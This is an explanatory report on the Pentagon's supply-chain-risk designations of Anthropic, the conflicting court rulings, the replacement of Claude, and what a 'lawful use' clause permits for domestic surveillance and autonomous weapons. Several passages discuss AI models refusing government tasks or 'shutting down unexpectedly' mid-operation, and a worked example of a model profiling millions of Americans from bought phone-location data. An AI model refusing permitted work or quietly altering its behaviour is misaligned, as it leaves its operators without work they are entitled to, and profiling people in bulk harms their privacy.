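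This is a more serious concern than a remote off switch, and a lawful-use clause would not remove it, because a model trained to respect privacy might not readily carry out a surveillance task even if its maker had dropped every contractual limit. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concern is therefore a better reason to test models thoroughly and keep a choice of suppliers than to exclude one company.

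A contractual limit can also act as a veto in a weaker sense, because officials who intend to honour a contract will rule out what it forbids, even if nobody can stop them. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government in the appeals case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses. The uncertainty is greatest at the edges of a prohibition. For instance, a military lawyer might struggle to say how many Americans' records Claude could search before the work became mass surveillance. This is a real problem, but it is likely to lead to a contract dispute or a cautious decision not to use Claude for a task, rather than to a model that stops working in battle.

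The same technical fact also makes the limits less useful to the people they were meant to protect, because Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to police itself. If a Pentagon office had used Claude to search Americans' records in bulk on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a partner, if at all.

The contractual restrictions still had some value. Most officials try to follow their contracts, and the partners that had accepted the usage policy would have had grounds to object to a breach. Anthropic could also have gone to court or declined to supply the next model. Withholding the next model may have been its strongest option, since AI models age quickly and the company could not update the copy already installed. A lawful-use clause would have removed the contractual basis for most of these responses and given Anthropic no better view of what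 the Pentagon was doing.

### Anthropic's position on 1 May

When the Pentagon announced its agreements with other companies, Anthropic was only partly shut out of government. A California injunction in March had suspended Trump's order and the Section 3252 designation, so other agencies could use Claude again. The Section 4713 designation remained in force because the D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend it. That designation prevented contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.

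Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by between half and all, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed to news of Anthropic's revenue growth that spring, but the injunction was already protecting the company by then.

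Officials reportedly hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give way. The agreements weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon would no longer depend on Claude for classified work. But Anthropic had refused the same demand in February, when it faced losing all its federal business, and it had offered to help the military move to another supplier. Even giving way might not have been enough, since government lawyers later argued that the risk of secret changes to Claude existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

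Meanwhile, the government wanted Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, and was making it available for defensive cybersecurity work before any public release. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. Around the same time, news reports cited by the California court described NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) as starting to deploy the model.

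The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is part of the Defense Department, so the Pentagon's removal order appears to cover it. The 180-day transition period does not obviously explain why the agency would start using a new Anthropic model. Breaking Defense noted on 1 May that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos despite the ban, but did not say what legal basis the agency had.

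Finding flaws in software may require less trust in a supplier than choosing targets, since engineers can check each flaw before acting on it. But if the reports are right, an agency that protects military secrets was installing a new model from a company that Hegseth had formally called a supply-chain risk. It is hard to believe officials there expected Anthropic to sabotage the model.

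## The court rulings on Anthropic and the replacement of Claude

Two federal courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's exclusion. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the Section 3252 designation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Anthropic can therefore sell to the rest of the government, but not to the Pentagon or to contractors for use in Pentagon work.

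### Why two courts heard the dispute

A company excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review the exclusion, so Anthropic challenged its Section 4713 designation there. It challenged the Section 3252 designation before a trial court in California, mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. It also challenged Trump's and Hegseth's social media orders in the California case.

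The two laws look alike, but they differ in ways that mattered to the judges:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
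| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or the information on it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier, even as a subcontractor, from purchases for national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice under the statute | Notice and a chance to reply beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |

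Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires him to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered.

The difference in definitions matters most for a supplier that restricts its product openly. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and tells every customer so, it would be hard to call the company an adversary subverting a military system. It is easier to argue that the company is a "person" who "manipulates" how a product works, although the neighbouring words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", suggest that Congress meant something more hostile.

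### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Lin's first ruling, on 26 March, was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. It restored the situation that existed before Trump's and Hegseth's posts of 27 February. Under the order, the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still lawfully move to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

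In August, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation were not protected. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was arguing publicly about the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which remains a matter of public concern even when a contract is at stake.

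Lin drew her evidence of motive largely from the government's statements. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. But the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

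Lin also relied on the fact that the sanctions came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but she gave this timing too much weight. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth had set the deadline of 27 February and threatened the designation, so sanctions on that date would also be expected if the refusal alone had triggered them. Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence, because a supplier's press interviews have very little bearing on whether its software is safe.

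Government lawyers asked for the more lenient test that courts apply when the government acts as an employer or a contracting party. Lin held that this test did not apply to an order telling every agency to drop a company and every military contractor to stop doing business with it. She added that the government would lose under the lenient test too, because the measures went far beyond what a hypothetical risk of tampering could justify. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

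The due process claim concerned notice. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the Fifth Amendment protects a company when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to be considered for federal work. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That court had held that the government must normally warn a company and let it respond before applying such a label, unless it can show a particular need for haste.

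Lin found no such need here. She also thought a warning would have made a practical difference. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and the company could quickly have explained that it had no access to deployed models. Secrecy was not an obstacle either, since the government later filed its entire record in public.

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, rather than open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions on the law described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She called the government's reading "breathtakingly broad". She reasoned that many software vendors could slip something harmful into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public.

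The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one, and Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government argued that these errors were harmless. Lin disagreed because the steps were the law's main protection against misuse.

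Lin also found the designation arbitrary. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The only earlier supporting document was a vendor's preliminary report dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the alleged risks. The justification changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext.

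Anthropic lost some claims. It had argued that Trump's order exceeded his powers and so violated the separation of powers. Lin held that a president who oversteps a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had not shown a clear breach of his constitutional authority. She also rejected parts of its case against individual agencies. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken steps to comply with the ban but had not taken final action. Four others, including the Federal Reserve Board, had not taken part.

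The government asked Lin to return the designation to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force. She cancelled it instead, because the errors were substantive as well as procedural, and because the government had not shown that five months under the injunction had caused any harm. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

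Anthropic had asked the appeals court in March to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused, without deciding who was likely to win. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and weighed the harm to each side. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but described this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They saw the harm on the government's side as judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. They also noted that Amodei had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told staff that the company was now second in the App Store.

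Granting the request would probably have harmed the military less than the judges suggested. The Pentagon itself was keeping Claude for up to six months, and Lin had already suspended the other designation without forcing anyone to use the model. The judges' concern makes more sense for contractors, who in that case could have kept building Claude into Pentagon systems.

The court did agree to hear the case quickly. Meanwhile, the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The court joined the two petitions, so the opinion carries two case numbers, 26-1049 and 26-1162.

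In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. He relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

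He probably meant refusals, since Anthropic has no remote off switch. The Pentagon can test for refusals, but no test covers every request a soldier might make.

The majority rejected the constitutional claims that Lin had accepted, and its discussion of them was shorter. On due process, it found that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest them. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

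Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the May hearing, Bloomberg Government reported, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. Rao, by contrast, had called Claude "a fundamental black box", a description that applies equally to its competitors.

### The request for a rehearing

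On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which the full court would decide the case again, rather than a panel of three judges. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November. The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November, with no settlement on record.

The main criticism of the ruling concerns how the majority read the statute. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) says the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress had described in its own words the threats it was worried about. Frazier accepts that such descriptions do not settle what a law means, but argues that they should count for more when the disputed words are as open as "otherwise manipulate", because almost any deliberate feature of a product manipulates how it functions. On the broadest reading, every AI company that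 trains its model to refuse something, including the Pentagon's new suppliers, would be a potential supply-chain risk.

The majority could answer that most companies would never face an exclusion, because the secretary must still find it necessary. That requirement leaves much to his judgment, particularly if courts defer to him on necessity too.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The Hesai decision may be a better reason to expect a rehearing. Anthropic sent the panel a new decision, very likely Hesai, on 19 August, the day after Hesai was decided. Five weeks later the panel accepted notice after the fact. The full court may want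 to reconcile the two rulings, although Section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice in urgent cases and the panel may have thought this was enough.

### Where the two courts disagree

The rulings conflict partly because the courts applied different laws. Only Section 3252, the law before Lin, requires an "adversary", so a judge could consistently hold that Anthropic's open restrictions fell outside it but within Section 4713, the law before the D.C. Circuit. Lin also reviewed Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which had the angriest language and the weakest legal basis and were not before the D.C. Circuit.

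The courts did disagree about motive, however. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiation, and both courts considered Michael's memorandum. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism drove the decision, while Katsas concluded that its refusal of a contract term did. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, a position the company had held for years without losing Pentagon business. Lin asked whether it was punishing Anthropic for taking this dispute to the press, which is closer to what Michael wrote.

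Katsas's account explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop buying Claude, but it explains less well why that required a security designation, since a customer that cannot get the terms it wants can buy elsewhere. The government's best answer is that Claude might still reach military systems through contractors and subcontractors. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already dealt with it. But the rule she cited covers suppliers the government has barred or suspended, or proposes to bar, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include Claude. The government's argument was therefore stronger than she allowed, but the Pentagon could still have tried writing a ban on Claude into its contracts before designating Anthropic a security risk.

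The courts also drew different conclusions from Claude's refusals. Lin saw no sign of bad faith in those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered. Katsas thought bad faith mattered little, because even a well-meant restriction can stop a model from doing its job. Both points are reasonable, since a refusal is poor evidence that a company will commit sabotage but decent evidence that its model may be unsuitable for some military tasks. It remains doubtful whether Congress meant "supply chain risk" to cover unsuitability.

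Katsas and Lin also differed over the operation abroad, widely understood to be the January raid in Venezuela. Katsas treated the episode as a contract dispute, while Lin described it as a single comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Lin's is probably the more reliable account of what Anthropic did, because it is more specific and the government did not dispute Amodei's assurance that the company had no objection. Officials may still have been worried at the time.

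### What contractors may do with Claude

After both rulings, a defence contractor may not supply Claude to the Pentagon, build it into a product for the Pentagon, or use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The contractor may still use Claude on work for commercial customers and other federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon had not forbidden contractors to use the model on work for anyone else, and Lin's judgment blocks Hegseth's attempt to forbid such use.

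Work that serves both the Pentagon and other customers is harder to classify. A company that writes radar software for the Navy and scheduling software for hospitals, for example, can use Claude on the hospital product but not on the radar. The rule is less clear if both products share code that engineers wrote with Claude's help, or if the company's lawyers use Claude to summarise a Navy contract. In March, Amodei argued that the designation covered only use "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. That reading would probably exempt the lawyers, and perhaps the shared code, but it comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it. The Pentagon's removal order applies the prohibition to all contracts with its industrial suppliers, which leaves room for a stricter reading.

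Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful. Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott quietly, by declining to give new contracts to companies that keep working with Anthropic, and such a refusal would be hard to prove. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely goes further than the law requires, but for a company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, it may be cheaper than keeping two separate sets of tools.

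The trade association CCIA had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company selling the Pentagon ordinary software under a restrictive licence now has some reason to wonder whether a dispute over the licence could end in a designation. The risk for any one company is probably low, since the government has hardly ever used the law this way, but a designation would do serious harm.

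### The move off Claude

Neither case obliged the Pentagon to keep Claude, so the replacement went ahead while the judges deliberated. Vincent reported in September that, according to Michael, about 90 percent of the move on classified systems was complete by the 10th of that month. Maven, the targeting software through which the military had used Claude in the Iran war, had switched earlier. The Pentagon expected to finish by October but does not appear to have announced that it has.

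The Pentagon was already late in replacing Claude. Hegseth's limit of six months for the transition expired on 27 August, and the chief information officer's 180-day deadline passed at the start of September. The delay supports Michael's complaint in the spring that the military could not simply switch to another supplier. It also suggests that commanders were in no great hurry to stop using the model.

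The Pentagon had told Lin's court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions. By her August judgment, the government had not claimed to have found any. Such a finding would have helped its case considerably, though the lack of a claim doesn't prove the software was free of intrusions.

The replacement of Claude was so far along that an Anthropic victory on rehearing would not by itself return the model to classified networks. The Pentagon could still prefer its new suppliers and insist on a lawful-use clause. Anthropic would regain the right to compete for military work, and contractors could again build Claude into what they sell the Pentagon unless their contracts forbade it. Reuters reported that Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars and says the designation has also hurt its reputation as it prepares to list its shares.

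## What "lawful use" permits: surveillance and autonomous weapons

A lawful-use clause on its own forbids only what the law already forbids, so its effect on the two uses Anthropic refused to allow depends on statutes, court rulings and presidential orders, most of them older than frontier models. These restrict some kinds of surveillance of Americans tightly and others hardly at all. No statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren noted in July, and the Pentagon sets the main rules on them itself.

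### The law on surveillance of Americans

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search a home or listen to someone's calls. The amendment gives much less protection to information that a person has given to a company. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally cannot expect privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it made an exception for location records, requiring police to get a warrant before demanding a week or more of a person's movements from a phone company. The Court called that ruling narrow and said it did not address national security.

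The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. An agency that wants to tap the phone of an American suspected of spying for Russia needs approval from a special court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, is the main authority for collecting intelligence abroad. No court approves that collection in advance. The order requires agencies to follow procedures, approved by the attorney general, for handling what they learn about Americans. But a president can amend the order without Congress.

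Spying on foreigners also brings in a great deal of data about Americans, which is called incidental collection. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security law expert, gives a typical case. An agency looking for al-Qaeda messages taps an undersea cable and picks up the communications of millions of Americans. Roughly speaking, the agency is not allowed to seek out those communications, but it can keep them once it has them. It can then search them only in a targeted way, such as by looking for one person it suspects of spying.

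The post also warns that officials use ordinary words in special senses. It says the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean searching such a database en masse, not building one. Its example is James Clapper, who as director of national intelligence told Congress under oath that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans. Clapper later called the answer a mistake, so the example supports the point less clearly than the post suggests. But the warning is still useful, because a promise not to conduct "mass surveillance" is hard to assess until the Pentagon defines the term.

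The largest gap in the legal limits on surveillance is commercial data. Data brokers buy information from phone apps, advertisers and other businesses and resell it, including to government agencies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that agencies may lawfully buy this data. He said the law does not prohibit an agency from buying large amounts of it and analysing it with AI, even though this might in effect be mass surveillance.

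Incidental collection happens when an agency taps a cable to pursue someone else and gets Americans' messages as a by-product. Rules on foreign surveillance apply to what the agency does next. Warren's July letter treats bought data as a form of incidental collection, but an agency that buys a dataset covering Americans acquires their data on purpose.

### An example: phone-location records

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office wants to find foreign spies near American military bases. It buys a year of location records for ten million phones from a broker. The records list advertising codes instead of names. The office loads them onto a classified network and asks a model to identify each phone's owner and write a profile of that person.

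| Step | Main legal limit | Does a judge approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the records | No statute forbids the purchase, and *Carpenter* may not apply to it | No |
| Store and search them | Intelligence procedures under Executive Order 12333 | No |
| Match each phone to a person | The same procedures | No |
| Write a profile of each person | The same procedures, and the Privacy Act | No |
| Tap the phone of someone who looks suspicious | FISA or the ordinary wiretap law | Yes |

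The purchase is the step lawyers dispute most. Astral Codex Ten is probably too confident in describing certain phone-location data as the main enforceable exception to the government's freedom to use what it buys, based on the 2018 *Carpenter* ruling. That case was about police who compelled a phone company to hand over records, whereas a broker sells them willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for commercial data. A court could disagree, but only if someone brought a case.

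A model can easily match phones to people. A phone that is at one house every night and at one shipyard every weekday probably belongs to a shipyard worker who lives in that house, and a public property register may supply the name. The model can then add any other data the office has bought, such as search histories or financial data, and note that the phone's owner visits a particular church or clinic.

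The Privacy Act of 1974 generally prohibits federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as whom they worship with or which protests they attend. This counts against Astral Codex Ten's claim that the government could now lawfully have a model give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, because a score based on political speech would conflict with both the act and the First Amendment. But the act has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement, and people can hardly enforce it against profiles they don't know about.

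The office therefore involves a judge only at the end, when it wants to listen to someone, and by then it may already know where that person sleeps, works and prays.

The same rules apply whether a model or an analyst does the work, but a model reduces the labor required. If an analyst needed an hour for each profile, ten million profiles would take about 5,000 analysts a year, and no office would assign that many. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about searching messages. Software could always search for a dissident's name, but the dissident's friends could avoid detection by not using it. A language model can find messages about the dissident even if they omit the name.

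It is unclear how close the Pentagon is to doing any of this. Warren wrote that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' data, but she had to ask whether it buys location data in bulk and whether it analyses such data with AI. A bare lawful-use clause would not rule out the profiles in the example, though a restriction like Anthropic's probably would have.

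Which office runs the project might also matter. Military operations generally come under Title 10 of the US Code and intelligence work under Title 50, and some Pentagon agencies do both. A supplier could try to limit its exposure by excluding Title 50 work, which would keep its model away from most of what the NSA does. But Nolan points out that the DIA also works under Title 10, where it could analyse the same purchased records. Legal scholars say the line between Title 10 and Title 50 work is increasingly blurred.

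### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

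Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might instead decide beforehand where a weapon may search, for how long and for which targets. The Pentagon kept the wording when it revised the directive in 2023, and American diplomats have long relied on it in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to an annotated copy of the directive from the think tank CNAS (2023).

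The directive does not define "appropriate". In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the US government calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and kinds of warfare. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile and a drone over a city usually has more time. Astral Codex Ten objects that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

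The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials, who must approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Michael), and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The panel must approve it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition in Michael's place.

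At the first review, officials check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop the attack or ask an operator if it can't. They also consider the risk to people and things that are not targets. At the second review, they want evidence from realistic tests, including some against an enemy who is trying to fool the system. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers examine the weapon at both reviews.

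A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. If a weapon relied on a frontier model, replacing the model with its successor could count as such a change. Having to review the weapon again would make it hard to meet Hegseth's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their release.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing or the human-judgment rule:

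- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Defences for bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as incoming missiles.
- Similar supervised defences for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.
- Systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, as a jammer does.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require anyone to tell Congress.

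The directive does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that aren't weapons. Software that only suggests targets to an officer, as Maven reportedly did in Iran, would probably not need the senior review, even if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion.

Mike Horowitz, then in charge of the policy at the Pentagon, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it does not cover the police, border agencies or the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

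Congress did not enact the directive, so the department can rewrite it. Trump ordered a rewrite in June and also wants a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for updating the definitions without replacing them. The definitions matter because they determine which weapons the senior officials see.

### An example: a drone that chooses its target

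Suppose an Army unit has to stop enemy tanks from crossing a river, and the enemy is jamming the radio links that drone pilots need. An operator spots six tanks on a road and sends drones to attack that formation. The drones steer themselves for the last few kilometres. Under the directive, they count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the formation, so they don't need senior review.

Now suppose the operator has not found any tanks, and instead tells the drones to attack any tank of a certain model that appears along a 20-kilometre stretch of river in the next hour. The directive specifies that a type of tank is not a "specific target group", so these drones are autonomous weapons and need both approvals. The same would be true of drones that look for people carrying rifles, who are much harder to tell apart from civilians than tanks are. The directive forbids neither kind of drone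 and leaves the decision to the reviewers.

The law of war applies in every version. Whoever orders the attack must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. A commander who sent rifle-seeking drones into a town where farmers carry guns could well break that law, but one who sent tank-seeking drones to an empty riverbank at night probably would not.

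If the unit skipped the senior review, it would violate department policy and its officers might face discipline, but destroying an enemy tank would not become a war crime for that reason. Because a use can break the Pentagon's rules and still be lawful, a clause that requires only lawful use probably does not include Directive 3000.09. A company that wants the directive to bind its customer has to write it into the contract.

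Drones of this kind are already in use, though the August 2026 reports concern Russia and Ukraine, not the United States. On 6 July, a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. Once near, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its software was trained to recognise, then hit a wall and exploded.

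The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officers and drone experts. The drones had no antennas, so nobody could have steered them by radio. Their onboard computers were unencrypted, and investigators found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of targets to attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. Ukraine has tested self-targeting drones too.

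NVIDIA made the small computer that guided the drone, which is unrelated to its May agreement with the Pentagon. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, and NVIDIA told Kramer that it does not sell the part in Russia, where buyers get it through resellers. The drone was apparently running image-recognition software trained for one job, not a frontier model, so withholding frontier models from the military would not prevent weapons like this one.

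The American definitions fit this case poorly because a person chose the gas station and the drone chose what to hit there. If the tanks at that station count as a specific group the operator selected, the drone was semi-autonomous, and an American version would not have needed the senior review. If the operator chose only a place, and the drone would have struck any propane tank it saw, it was autonomous. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the strike as having no human in the loop, which is true of the final choice of target but not of the decision to attack a gas station.

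Opinions differ on whether such weapons make war worse. The Red Cross opposes AI weapons that operate without human control. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell has no way to identify what it is about to hit. Astral Codex Ten accepts that some autonomous weapons will be necessary, but worries about losing a check on abuse of power, because soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to shoot at protesters, and drones would not. This concern applies more to the use of force at home than to battlefield targets such as tanks, and making drones more accurate would not address it.

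### Which law counts, who decides and who could sue

Laws can change during a contract, so "lawful" could mean lawful when the parties signed or lawful at the time of use. The second reading is usual, according to Astral Codex Ten, although OpenAI officials have said they intended the first in their own agreement. A lawful-use clause that doesn't specify a date gives a supplier little basis for arguing that the law at signing still applies.

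Under the usual reading, a change in the law could narrow or widen what the Pentagon may do with a model. If Congress banned the purchase of Americans' location data next year, the profiling project would immediately fall outside the clause, without renegotiation. If the president instead loosened the procedures under Executive Order 12333, the Pentagon could do more with the same model, and the supplier would have agreed to it in advance. Loosening the procedures is easier because it doesn't need a vote, and the new procedures might not be public.

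The Pentagon's own lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful. Above them is the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch and are often secret. After the attacks of September 2001, that office advised that President George W. Bush could authorise the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme. The government later put it under the FISA court's supervision, and Congress ended it with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. In 2002, the government might not have told a supplier with a lawful-use clause about the programme, but if it had, it would have said the programme was lawful.

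A letter published in March by Senator Warner's office (2026) complained of "the routine sidelining of military attorneys" in recent strikes in Latin America. A promise of lawful use offers less protection if the lawyers who judge legality have less influence. The letter concluded that insisting on "any lawful use" exposed American companies to legal uncertainty and reputational damage.

A court could overrule the government's lawyers, but few people are in a position to ask it to:

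- **The supplier** could sue for breach of contract if the Pentagon used its model illegally. It would have to find out first, and a company that cannot see the prompts may never do so. It would also be suing a very large customer, after watching what happened to Anthropic.
- **An American with a profile** could claim a violation of the Fourth Amendment or the Privacy Act, but must show a real injury. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. Someone whose data the Pentagon had bought in secret would face the same difficulty.
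- **The family of someone killed abroad** would have even less chance, since American courts have generally declined to review military strikes overseas.

In practice, the more useful checks are inspectors general, the congressional committees with access to secret programmes, and insiders who object. Inspectors general have found abuses of incidental collection before, according to Astral Codex Ten, but they usually step in after the abuse has happened.

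### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, and that existing law and policy are enough. Trump's June memorandum, which gives that position some support, bars AI that would "enable unauthorized surveillance" and makes commanders at every level personally accountable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026).

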